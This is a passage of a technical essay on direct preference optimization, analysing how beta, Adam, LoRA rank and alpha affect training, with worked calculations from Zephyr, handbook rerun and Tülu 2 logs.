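Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, breaks the cancellation only if the software adds it to the gradient before Adam rescales the gradient. AdamW, the usual variant, applies decay separately, so beta still cancels. Decay shrinks an adapter towards zero, which moves the model towards the reference if the adapter started at zero. In full-parameter DPO, it shrinks the model's own weights and so moves them away from the reference. Both effects are tiny in a short run. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and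 a decay setting of 0.01, 1,000 steps shrink a weight by 0.1%. Extra loss terms, such as the one AgileRL adds for preferred answers, also break the cancellation unless beta multiplies them.

### When beta starts to matter

*Unit Scaling* (2023) states that Adam cancels a gradient multiplier only if the multiplier stays constant over all steps. The beta at the front of the gradient is constant but the sigmoid factor is not, so beta eventually affects the run through the sigmoid factor. That factor reaches 0.1 when $\beta m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which corresponds to a raw margin $m$ of 22 nats for a beta of 0.1 and 220 nats for a beta of 0.01.

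| Sigmoid factor | Raw margin, beta 0.5 | Raw margin, beta 0.1 | Raw margin, beta 0.05 | Raw margin, beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 22 | 44 | 220 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 46 | 92 | 460 |

If both answers have 250 tokens, a margin of 22 nats requires an average change of 0.044 nats per token, or about 4% in each token's probability. A margin of 220 nats requires 0.44 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of a typical token in the preferred answer by about 1.55 and divides that of a typical token in the rejected answer by the same factor.

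Suppose a run ends with a raw margin of 15 nats. With beta at 0.1, the sigmoid factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, so beta has had some effect. With beta at 0.01, it has only fallen to 0.46, so the loss has been almost linear in the margin throughout, and reducing beta to 0.001 would hardly change the policy. The learning rate and the number of steps limit the margin in such a run. All pairs also have nearly equal weight, much as in the unweighted version that Rafailov and colleagues warned about, so a very small beta is risky with a high learning rate or many epochs.

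Beta also changes how much the policy learns from each pair. Suppose one pair has a margin of 30 nats and another has a margin of −30, perhaps because its label is wrong. With beta at 0.1, their sigmoid factors are 0.05 and 0.95, so the second pair has 20 times the weight of the first. With beta at 0.01, the factors are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.57. Adam cannot cancel this difference in weighting because it receives only the combined gradient of the batch. A larger beta therefore stops training from widening margins that are already large, but it also concentrates training on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong, including any with bad labels.

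If the sigmoid factors of all pairs fall together, Adam partly compensates. Suppose the factor is 0.5 for 500 steps and 0.1 afterwards, with otherwise identical gradients. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, the steps soon shrink to about a fifth of their original size. They recover to 43% after 1,000 more steps, as the older, larger gradients lose weight in Adam's running average of squared gradients. Real gradients also become noisier as most pairs are learned, which makes Adam's steps smaller. The thresholds in the table therefore mark where beta begins to affect training, and the margin can keep growing beyond them.

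### Preferences that always point the same way

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that beta may not restrain the optimal policy at all. If every judge prefers one answer to another, the preference probability is 1, which the Bradley–Terry model can give only if the difference in reward is infinite. The exact solution then gives the losing answer a probability of zero for any positive beta.

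The loss shows the same thing. For a single label, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches its lower limit of zero. If judges instead prefer the first answer with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, or

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With beta at 0.1, the raw margin that minimizes the DPO loss is 13.9 nats if 80% of judges prefer the first answer, 46 nats if 99% do, and infinite if all do.

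Preference labels can be unanimous in a dataset even when people disagree. If each pair has only one label, the winner always has 100% of the observed votes. Even with four independent labels per pair, a preference shared by 80% of judges would get a unanimous vote 41% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore expect overfitting to be a serious problem for language models, where the number of possible prompts and answers is enormous.

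They tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible answers, a, b and c. In the dataset, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained a policy of three numbers with Adam for 18,000 steps. DPO ended up giving a all of the probability for every beta they tried. They also tested a new method, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that pulls the raw margin towards a target of $1/(2\beta)$. When beta is 0.1, the target is 5 nats, and the loss pulls the margin back if it exceeds that. With a large beta, the IPO policy stayed close to the reference.

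This settles what happens at the optimum, but beta can still affect where a run stops before reaching it. If beta is 0.1, each additional 23 nats of an already large margin cuts the sigmoid factor tenfold. Training ten times as long with plain gradient descent on one pair would therefore add about 23 nats, or about 230 if beta were 0.01. The toy experiment gave DPO plenty of time, since 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 let each of the three numbers move by up to about 180. A language model is usually trained on each pair only a few times.

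Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit this kind of overfitting. They also suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model may be less prone to it because, in practice, the reward model underfits the labels. It therefore assigns finite rewards even where the best fit would be infinite, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

### Noisy labels and limited capacity

The IPO argument assumes that the policy can set the probability of every answer separately. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so a change that widens one margin can narrow another. If similar pairs have conflicting labels and the model cannot separate them, the loss is lowest when the model fits their average label, which makes the optimal margin finite again.

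Real datasets contain conflicting judgments. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) notes that popular preference datasets include noisy labels, although methods like DPO treat each label as certain. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give a related result for estimating an annotator's bias towards an attribute such as length. The best estimate of this bias is infinite if the annotator picks the longer answer whenever the lengths differ, and finite if the choices are mixed.

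However, noise helps only if the model cannot memorize individual labels. A model that can distinguish every pair can fit each label separately, including the wrong ones, which makes the optimal margins infinite again. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* also argues that, with enough noisy pairs, the DPO optimum can give high probability to tokens that never appear in a preferred answer. Noisy labels are therefore not a reliable substitute for stopping early.

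A rough count suggests that a low-rank adapter has enough capacity to memorize preference labels. The count follows one by Thinking Machines for reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a problem yields about one bit of information. Earlier work had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with 3 million parameters, could hold about 6 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the labels of 64,000 pairs would take up about 1% of that capacity.

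This count leaves out how hard it is for training to find weights that store the labels. It also leaves out the text of the answers, which DPO makes more or less likely and which contains far more information than the labels. Still, the count gives little reason to expect choosing rank 16 over rank 64 to protect a DPO run from overfitting.

### The first step of an adapter

Rank and alpha also affect the size of the steps from the start of training. In full-parameter training, Adam's first step changes every weight that has a gradient by almost exactly the learning rate, because the running averages contain only one gradient, so their ratio is 1 or −1.

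In an adapter, the same rule applies to $A$ and $B$ instead of to the weight matrix $W$. If $G$ is the gradient that $W$ would have, the gradients of the two adapter matrices are

$$\nabla B = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top, \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top G$$

as He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, show in their own notation. Because $B$ starts at zero, only $B$ moves at the first step, and each of its entries changes by the learning rate, up or down. The resulting change in the weight matrix is $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\Delta B\,A$.

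Each entry of $\Delta W$ is $\alpha/r$ times a sum of $r$ products, and each product is the learning rate times an entry of $A$, with a plus or minus sign. PEFT's default initialization draws the entries of $A$ evenly from the range between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input width. For a width of 4096, their typical (root-mean-square) size is $1/\sqrt{3 \times 4096} \approx 0.009$. If the signs are uncorrelated, positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows with $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. The typical change in a weight is then

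$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\alpha}{r} \times \sqrt{r} \times 0.009 \;=\; \text{learning rate} \times 0.009 \times \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}$$

With rank 16 and alpha 16, the change in each weight is 0.036 times the learning rate. Full-parameter training at the same learning rate would change each weight about 28 times as much.

The result depends on how alpha changes with rank. Some people keep alpha fixed. Others set it to twice the rank, a practice He and colleagues trace to studies that found a fixed alpha could lead LoRA to low-rank solutions even at high rank. A third option is to replace $\alpha/r$ with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. The table gives the estimated first change per weight, as a multiple of the learning rate.

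| Rank | Alpha fixed at 16 | Alpha equal to twice the rank | Alpha 16, divided by √r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| 16 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.144 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| 256 | 0.009 | 0.289 | 0.144 |

Raising the rank from 16 to 256 makes the first step four times smaller if alpha is fixed and four times larger if alpha is twice the rank. Two experiments on the effect of rank could therefore give opposite results just because they set alpha differently.

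### What the estimate leaves out

These figures estimate the size of individual weight changes, and they depend on the assumption that the signs are uncorrelated. Adam sets the signs in $\Delta B$ to reduce the loss on the training examples, so for those examples the $r$ terms tend to reinforce each other. In the extreme case of a single token, they all change the layer's output in the same direction. Their sum then grows in proportion to $r$, which cancels the $1/r$ factor, so the change in output depends on alpha but not on rank.

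Thinking Machines similarly treat the adapter as an average of $r$ rank-1 pieces whose expected first updates are all the same, so the expected update of the average doesn't depend on $r$. In their supervised runs with alpha fixed at 32, the learning curves for different ranks were so close early in training that they suspected a bug. Much of what shrinks in the fixed-alpha column is random change that does little for the training examples, so the smaller numbers at higher ranks don't mean slower learning at first.

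Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, instead proved that, for very large ranks, learning is stable only if the multiplier is proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$, and that the usual $\alpha/r$ slows learning as rank grows. Under plain gradient descent, the change in $B$ is proportional to $\alpha/r$, and the forward pass multiplies by $\alpha/r$ again. Adding up $r$ reinforcing terms gives $\alpha^2/r$, which shrinks with rank, whereas a multiplier of $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ gives $\alpha^2$. Adam removes one of the two factors of $\alpha/r$ in the same way that it removes beta, and so removes most of the problem, at least at the first step.

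Kalajdzievski's experiments, however, used AdamW to train Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples, with ranks from 4 to 2,048. With $\alpha/r$, all ranks reached a similar loss, while with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ the higher ranks did better. But the main comparison used a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, and his multiplier also makes the steps larger at high rank. Rank 4 did not match the best high-rank runs at any learning rate he tested, which suggests that it was too small. A high rank with $\alpha/r$ might still have done as well as one with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ at a higher learning rate.

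Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. They concluded that the best learning rate does not depend on rank if the multiplier is proportional to $1/r$. If the multiplier is constant, as it is when alpha is twice the rank, quadrupling the rank should halve the best learning rate. Their sweeps on language and vision models broadly agreed with the theory. When the multiplier was proportional to $1/r$, the best rates for different ranks were usually within a factor of two of each other. They derived the theory for one adapted layer and one training example, in the limit of large width and rank, and did not test DPO.

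Neither first-step calculation gives the right learning rate for an adapter. In the single-token case, with inputs of typical size 1, full-parameter training would change the output about 440 times as much as a rank-16 adapter with alpha 16, not 28 times. The gap is smaller in the strongest direction, because the adapter concentrates its change in 16 directions. If the signs are random, the full update can multiply the length of an input by at most about 128 times the learning rate, and the adapter's update by at most about 40 times. Thinking Machines derived a ratio of adapter to full-parameter learning rate equal to the model's width divided by twice alpha. For a width of 4096 and their alpha of 32, this is 64, far above the ratio of about ten that they measured. The theory of Chen and colleagues implies that this ratio should grow with the square root of the width, but Thinking Machines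 found no such growth across 14 models.

Part of the discrepancy arises after the first step, because changes to $A$ start to affect the output as $B$ grows, which increases the adapter's effective step size. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, about 90 steps in the same direction would change an entry of $A$ by its typical initial size of 0.009. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, this would take 1,800 steps, more than many DPO runs have. $A$ would then stay close to its random starting values, and almost all the learning would happen in $B$. This fits Thinking Machines' preliminary finding that LoRA needs about 15 times the full-parameter learning rate in very short runs, compared with 10 times in longer ones.

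### Predictions for DPO experiments

If this account is right, two runs that differ only in beta should produce nearly the same policy when both stop at small raw margins. At margins of 10 nats, the sigmoid factor is 0.48 for a beta of 0.01 and 0.38 for a beta of 0.05. At 100 nats, the factors are 0.27 and 0.007, and the runs should differ clearly. Beta should therefore matter more with higher learning rates, more epochs and pairs that are easy to separate. An adapter run whose learning rate is too low should look insensitive to beta, even if full-parameter DPO on the same data is sensitive to it.

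With alpha fixed and the usual $\alpha/r$ multiplier, rank should have little effect on short runs. It should matter more in long runs on large datasets, where a small adapter may run out of capacity. When alpha is set to twice the rank, a higher rank also means larger steps. If the higher rank then gives better scores, the experimenter should repeat the low-rank run at higher learning rates, and if the difference disappears, step size was the cause.

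Using the same learning rate for adapter and full-parameter DPO puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their full-parameter learning rate when they switch to LoRA. The adapter then takes steps that are far too small and finishes with smaller margins, less drift and probably lower chat scores, much like a full-parameter run stopped early. Chen and colleagues describe one exception, an adapter with random numbers in $B$, zeros in $A$ and a multiplier of 1. The best learning rate for this setup, which is not the PEFT default, was close to that of full-parameter training in most of their models.

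An experimenter could tune the learning rate separately for each method, save several checkpoints from each run, and compare the KL divergence of checkpoints with equal chat scores. If the adapter still has the lower divergence, its low rank may be limiting drift.

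## What the Zephyr recipes show

Hugging Face released a full-parameter and a QLoRA version of its Zephyr chat model, both trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, along with the training logs. On test pairs, the full-parameter version ended with a raw margin of about 100 nats and the QLoRA version with about 66. Reruns by others suggest that different settings explain much of this gap.

### The original full-parameter run

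Tunstall and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral-7B to produce the original Zephyr-7B, first with SFT and then with three epochs of DPO at a beta of 0.1. They had not tried LoRA but expected it to give similar results.

The training log, reproduced with mlabonne's compressed copy of the model, *zephyr-7b-beta-5.0bpw-exl2*, shows heavy memorization. The training loss was about 0.50 near the end of the first epoch. It fell to 0.09 a hundred steps later, after training had begun to repeat the same pairs, and to around 0.01 in the third epoch. The loss on test pairs rose from 0.53 to 0.75, above the 0.69 of an untrained policy, while accuracy on those pairs stayed around 80%. The test loss rose because the policy widened its margins on wrongly ranked pairs as well as correctly ranked ones, and the loss on a wrongly ranked pair has no upper limit.

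The memorization did not hurt the chat scores. Tunstall and colleagues' SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and won 85.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. One epoch of DPO raised these to 7.00 and 86.1%, and the final three-epoch model reached 7.34 and 90.6%. The AlpacaEval gain from one epoch to three is nearly three times its standard error. The MT-Bench gain is less certain, since Interconnects' *RLHF progress* notes that people often treat differences of this size as noise.

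### The Alignment Handbook recipes

Hugging Face later published its settings in the Alignment Handbook, a public collection of training recipes. The handbook included a full-parameter recipe and a QLoRA recipe for Zephyr, both with one epoch of training instead of three.

The handbook also lowered beta from 0.1 to 0.01. In *Question*, eengad asked which beta a Gemma-based imitation of Zephyr had used, and the reply was 0.01, with a link to the handbook's full-parameter configuration. *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, a forum post about a workshop by two of the Zephyr authors, quotes the same value for QLoRA.

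| Setting | Original Zephyr | Handbook, full-parameter | Handbook, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Full-parameter SFT, one epoch | zephyr-7b-sft-full | zephyr-7b-sft-qlora |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate decay | Linear | Cosine | Cosine |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs per batch | 32 | 128 | 64 |
| Weight updates | About 5,800 | About 480 | About 950 |
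| Rank | None | None | Probably 16 |
| Alpha | None | None | Not on the model card |

The handbook columns describe the released models. The QLoRA model card does not list the rank either, but it can be estimated from the size of the adapter file. The copy in lewtun's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora-8e0975a* is 83.9 MB. A rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of Mistral-7B has 41.9 million parameters, which would take up 83.9 MB at 2 bytes per parameter. A rank-8 adapter stored at 4 bytes per parameter would be the same size, so rank 16 is likely but not certain.

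The adapter's learning rate is ten times the full-parameter rate, about the ratio that Thinking Machines found best in supervised training. This makes the comparison fairer than equal rates would, but it does not show that either rate was the best for DPO.

According to the commit history of the released adapter *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, Hugging Face staff uploaded one version in November 2023 and replaced it on 9 January 2024. They completed two runs that day, and the first lasted at least 1,900 steps, about twice as long as the run they kept.

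### Converting the logged rewards to nats

The two model cards do not list beta, but readers can calculate it from the logs by dividing a change in implicit reward by the matching change in log-probability. In the log on Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* card, the average reward of preferred answers fell from 0.0452 at step 100 to −0.8609 at the end. Their average log-probability fell from −245.63 to −336.25. Beta was therefore 0.9061 / 90.62, or 0.0100.

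The same calculation gives a beta of 0.01 for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* and 0.1 for the original Zephyr. Dividing each run's logged rewards by its beta puts all three on the same scale.

| Test result | Handbook, QLoRA | Handbook, full-parameter | Original Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.547 | 0.504 | 0.750 |
| Reward accuracy | 74.2% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| Reward margin | 0.664 | 0.998 | 3.796 |
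| Raw margin, nats | 66 | 100 | 38 |
| Change in preferred answers, nats | −86 | −105 | −45 |
| Change in rejected answers, nats | −153 | −205 | −83 |

The original Zephyr's reward margin is almost four times that of the handbook's full-parameter model, but its raw margin is less than half as large. The original took 12 times as many updates at the same peak learning rate, yet its raw margin was still smaller, which suggests that its larger beta limited the margin. The batch sizes and SFT models also differed, so beta may not be the only cause.

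In all three runs, preferred answers became less likely, and the margin grew because the log-probability of rejected answers fell further. For a preferred answer of 300 tokens, a fall of 86 nats averages 0.29 nats per token, which lowers the probability of a typical token by about 25%.

By these measures, QLoRA changed the model less than full-parameter training did. The log-probability of preferred answers fell 18% less, that of rejected answers fell 26% less, and the margin was a third smaller.

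The gap in accuracy is too small to show that either model is better. All the accuracies in the two handbook logs are multiples of 1/256, so the trainer probably averaged over 256 pairs. This would fit a test set of 2,000 pairs split between eight GPUs, with the log covering only one GPU's share. If so, the full-parameter model ranked 193 pairs correctly and the QLoRA model 190, and each accuracy has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The original Zephyr's accuracies are multiples of 1/64, so its 78.1% may represent 50 correct pairs out of 64.

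### How saturated the loss was

Beta restrains a run through the sigmoid factor, which starts at 0.5. At the average test margin, the factor was 0.34 for the QLoRA model, 0.27 for the full-parameter model and 0.02 for the original Zephyr. The handbook runs therefore appear only partly saturated, and the original almost completely saturated.

However, individual margins vary widely around the average. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 66 nats, and 74.2% are above zero, their standard deviation must be about 100 nats. The same method gives about 145 nats for the full-parameter model and 49 for the original. The losses predicted from these curves are within 0.04 of the logged losses, so the bell curve is a reasonable approximation.

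| Sigmoid factor on test pairs | Handbook, QLoRA | Handbook, full-parameter | Original Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the average margin | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Estimated average over all pairs | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

For the original Zephyr, the average factor over all pairs is more than ten times the factor at the average margin. Most of that average comes from the 22% of test pairs that the policy ranked wrongly, whose factors are between 0.5 and 1.

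The original run was saturated on its training pairs, though, and the policy learns only from those. A pair's sigmoid factor is never larger than its loss, and the training loss was at most 0.022 at every logged point in the third epoch, so the average factor had fallen to less than a twentieth of its initial value. In the handbook runs, the policy saw each pair only once, so the training loss stayed close to the test loss. When those runs ended, their gradients still had well over half their initial strength on average, and the falling learning rate had done more than beta to stop the updates.

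The spread also limits how precisely 256 pairs can measure the average margin. The standard error is about 6 nats for QLoRA and 9 for the full-parameter model. The 33-nat gap between the two averages is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably not due to which pairs happened to be in the test.

### Differences other than the adapter

The two released models started DPO from different SFT models. Subtracting the change in log-probability during DPO from the final log-probability gives the value under each reference model. The preferred answers had an average log-probability of −250 under the QLoRA run's reference model and −263 under the full-parameter run's. If both logs cover the same 256 pairs, the two policies differed by an average of 13 nats on the preferred answers before DPO.

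The two SFT models may also have differed in capability. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Mistral-7B scored 61.0, the handbook's full-parameter SFT model 57.6, and one user's rerun of the QLoRA SFT recipe 59.8. Full-parameter SFT apparently reduced capability more, so a test of lost capability after DPO would partly measure losses from SFT.

The full-parameter run used batches twice as large as the QLoRA run's and made half as many updates. It also used 16-bit base weights, while the QLoRA run used 4-bit ones. Each of these differences could affect the margin.

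A wrong reference model is a less likely cause. At step 100, the QLoRA run's average rewards were 0.045 for preferred answers and 0.012 for rejected ones, which correspond to log-probability differences of 4.5 and 1.2 nats between the policy and the reference. The policy was therefore still close to the reference, as it should be early in training.

### Reruns of both recipes

Several people reran the handbook recipes and posted the results on Hugging Face. In every case, the logged rewards and log-probabilities are consistent with a beta of 0.01.

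Four other full-parameter runs have model cards, and three of them started from Hugging Face's own SFT model. One *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* rerun used the official settings and reached a raw margin of 96 nats with 76.6% accuracy. Another, with random seed 615, reached 94 nats and 76.2%, and the third reached 100 nats and 78.5%. Across these three and the official run, margins ranged from 94 to 100 nats and accuracy from 75.4% to 78.5%. The accuracy range is wider than the gap between the official full-parameter and QLoRA models.

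The remaining full-parameter run, statking's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, had a margin of 82 nats, 18 below the official full-parameter model's. It started from a separate copy of the SFT model and used newer software, but kept the official learning rate and batch size. So changing the SFT model or software, with no adapter involved, may produce a gap more than half as large as the one between the two official models.

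Batch size varied much more among the QLoRA reruns, mainly because people had different numbers of GPUs. The *r-zephyr-7b-beta-qlora* replication used eight GPUs and batches of 128 pairs. Batches had 12 pairs in a *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* rerun on three GPUs, 8 in WL2928's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* and 4 in daijiao's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*. All of them kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and trained for one epoch, so the runs with small batches made many more updates at that rate.

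| QLoRA run | Pairs per batch | Updates | Raw margin, nats | Change in preferred answers, nats | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-zephyr | 128 | 480 | 78 | −94 | 77.3% |
| Official | 64 | 950 | 66 | −86 | 74.2% |
| Three-GPU rerun | 12 | 5,100 | 107 | −286 | 72.6% |
| WL2928 | 8 | 7,600 | 131 | −330 | 75.1% |
| daijiao | 4 | 15,300 | 158 | −307 | 72.8% |

The three runs with small batches all ended with larger margins than any of the full-parameter runs. An adapter on a 4-bit base can therefore move the policy at least this far in one epoch. The cards do not list the adapter rank for these runs, so it may differ from the official adapter's.

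daijiao's run also started from Hugging Face's full-parameter SFT model, as the official full-parameter run did. It reached a margin of 158 nats against 100, but with 32 times as many updates. Different SFT models cannot explain that result, although the adapter run used a 4-bit copy of the starting weights.

The number of updates also affects which part of the adapter learns. Under the default initialization, an entry of the $A$ matrix can move by only about a quarter of its typical initial size over 950 updates, with the learning rate averaging about half its peak. Nearly all the learning in the official run must therefore have happened in $B$. Over 15,300 updates, an entry of $A$ can move by about four times its typical initial size, so daijiao's run had time to change both matrices a great deal.

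### Margin against drift

At the same margin, WL2928's QLoRA rerun drifted more than twice as far as the official full-parameter model, judging roughly by how much log-probability the preferred answers lost. Whenever the margin in the rerun's log was within about 3 nats of 100, preferred answers had lost between 218 and 271 nats. In the full-parameter model, they had lost 105 nats at that margin.

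Small batches are a likelier cause than the adapter. With batches of 128, the adapter run r-zephyr reached a margin of 78 nats while preferred answers lost 94 nats. That loss is within the range for full-parameter runs at the same batch size, where preferred answers had lost 62 to 105 nats when the margin was between 74 and 84, either at the end or partway through. A small batch gives a noisier gradient, and thousands of noisy steps can move a model a long way without improving its ranking of the answers.

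These figures are not KL divergences, but they give no support to the idea that a low-rank adapter automatically limits drift.

The larger margins did not bring higher accuracy either. WL2928 and daijiao both reported accuracies in multiples of 0.05 percentage points, which is consistent with evaluating on all 2,000 test pairs. daijiao's run had a larger margin than WL2928's (158 nats against 131) but lower accuracy (72.8% against 75.1%). Its loss was also higher (0.530 against 0.489), so the extra movement apparently included larger mistakes.

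### The run labelled "fix"

On 2 February 2024, less than a month after the official QLoRA run, Hugging Face trained another adapter, zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora-fix. Its model card lists the same learning rate, dataset and SFT model, but batches of 128 pairs instead of 64. The loss fell to 0.528, accuracy rose to 76.2%, and the reward margin rose to 0.794, or 79 nats.

It is not clear what lewtun's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora-fix* run fixed, because its commit history contains only automatic messages about training progress. The larger batch alone probably does not explain the larger margin, because it halved the number of updates and the QLoRA reruns with fewer pairs per batch had larger margins.

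The reference model may have changed. Its average log-probability for preferred answers was −246.4 in the fix run and −250.2 in the official run, although both cards name the same SFT model. A new version of the SFT adapter, a different way of loading or merging it, or a change in the software's text formatting could cause such a difference. r-zephyr's reference gave −247.5, much closer to the fix run, and its margin of 78 nats was almost the same as the fix run's.

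The official QLoRA model therefore looks like an outlier. With batches of 128, the two QLoRA runs ended at 78 to 79 nats and the full-parameter runs at 82 to 100, so the methods differed by 3 to 22 nats, compared with 33 for the official pair. Citing the official model cards as evidence that QLoRA DPO learns a third less probably overstates the difference.

### What the scores say about behaviour

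Neither official handbook model card reports an MT-Bench or AlpacaEval score, so the cards do not establish whether the larger margin made the full-parameter model a better assistant. Available scores for related models suggest that raw margin is a poor predictor of assistant quality.

The r-zephyr card includes results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Tunstall and colleagues reported four of the same tests for the original Zephyr.

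| Test | r-zephyr (QLoRA) | Original Zephyr (full-parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, science questions | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 46.3 | 57.4 |

The QLoRA model did slightly better on the first three tests and 11 points worse on TruthfulQA, even though its raw margin was twice as large. SFT models made with the handbook's recipes score about 42 on TruthfulQA, so the original Zephyr's DPO run seems to have changed this behaviour far more than the QLoRA run did, possibly because it trained for three epochs. UltraFeedback also took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, which could have inflated the original's score. The two runs differ in so many ways that the adapter may have contributed little to the TruthfulQA gap.

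One user reran the handbook's QLoRA recipe on a single A10G GPU and reported changing only the batch size per GPU, from 4 to 1, to save memory. The resulting model scored only 1.88 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 1. The SFT model it started from scored 6.37 in the same user's test, so the evaluation seems to have worked.

The user asked whether the batch size caused the low score. Going from eight GPUs to one reduces the batch size, so if the trainer combined gradients over two or four steps, as in Hugging Face's own runs, each update used only 2 or 4 pairs. The run would then have made between 15,000 and 31,000 updates at a learning rate Hugging Face had used with batches of 64. Excessive drift is a plausible explanation, because daijiao's run had a similar batch size and the log-probability of its preferred answers fell by 307 nats. A faulty merge or the wrong chat format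 could also produce a score this low, and the cause remains unknown.

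## What Tülu, Hermes 3 and later recipes show

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains all the weights in the DPO stage of its open Tülu and OLMo models. Nous Research instead trained a LoRA adapter in the DPO stage of its Hermes 3 models. Neither released a matching DPO run with the other method. Ai2 compared QLoRA with full-parameter training for Tülu 2, but only in the SFT stage.

### The QLoRA test in Tülu 2

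Tülu 2 is a family of chat models based on Llama 2. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares full-parameter SFT with QLoRA SFT at three model sizes, using about 326,000 training examples. It scores the models on eight benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TydiQA (questions in many languages).

| Size | SFT method | Average of eight | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TydiQA |
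|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full-parameter | 53.0 | 73.9 | 34.0 | 46.4 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 47.7 | 56.1 | 20.5 | 49.2 |
| 13B | Full-parameter | 60.8 | 78.9 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| 13B | QLoRA | 57.2 | 65.6 | 36.0 | 54.6 |
| 70B | Full-parameter | 73.4 | 86.6 | 73.0 | 53.6 |
| 70B | QLoRA | 71.0 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 60.9 |

The 73.4 looks like a misprint, because the eight scores behind it average 72.4, and another table in the paper also gives 72.4. If so, the gap at 70B is 1.4 points, not 2.4. The paper also gives two TruthfulQA scores for the full-parameter 7B model, 40.8 and 50.2, and using the higher one would widen the 7B gap from 5.3 points to 6.5. Either way, the gap shrinks as the models get larger.

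The widest gap was on AlpacaEval at 7B, where QLoRA scored 17.8 points lower than full-parameter training. GSM8K had the second-widest gap at 7B and 13B, and a slightly wider gap than AlpacaEval at 70B. On MMLU, the two methods were never more than 1.6 points apart.

QLoRA scored higher than full-parameter SFT on TydiQA at every model size, because both lowered the score but QLoRA lowered it less. The 70B model's score fell 9 points below the base model's with full-parameter SFT and 1.7 points with QLoRA. Biderman and colleagues described the same pattern for programming and mathematics, where LoRA learned less and forgot less than full-parameter training.

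The runs differed in more than the adapter. QLoRA training lasted five epochs instead of two, cut examples off at 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, and used different code and hardware. Its learning rate was 10⁻⁴, five times the full-parameter rate at 7B and 13B and ten times at 70B. Thinking Machines later found that a ratio of about ten worked best, so the 7B and 13B adapters may have learned too slowly. All the runs used batches of 128 examples, and Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full-parameter training, whatever the adapter's rank. However, Ivison and colleagues had tried various QLoRA settings in smaller experiments and kept the best ones that their compute budget allowed.

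### What the SFT result implies for DPO

Ivison and colleagues did not try QLoRA for DPO, citing its poor performance in SFT. They acknowledged that earlier work had found it effective for RLHF with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Their result is a good reason not to use QLoRA for both SFT and DPO, because a 7B model would start DPO with an AlpacaEval win rate of 56% instead of 74%. We can infer much less from this result about training a DPO adapter on top of a full-parameter SFT model.

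SFT also needs more adapter capacity than DPO. The Tülu 2 examples average 1,097 tokens, or about 358 million in total. A rank-64 adapter for the 7B model has 160 million parameters and, at the 2 bits per parameter used earlier, could store 320 million bits, which is less than one bit per token. By the same rough estimate, preference labels require far less storage, so an adapter that runs short of capacity in SFT could still have plenty for DPO.

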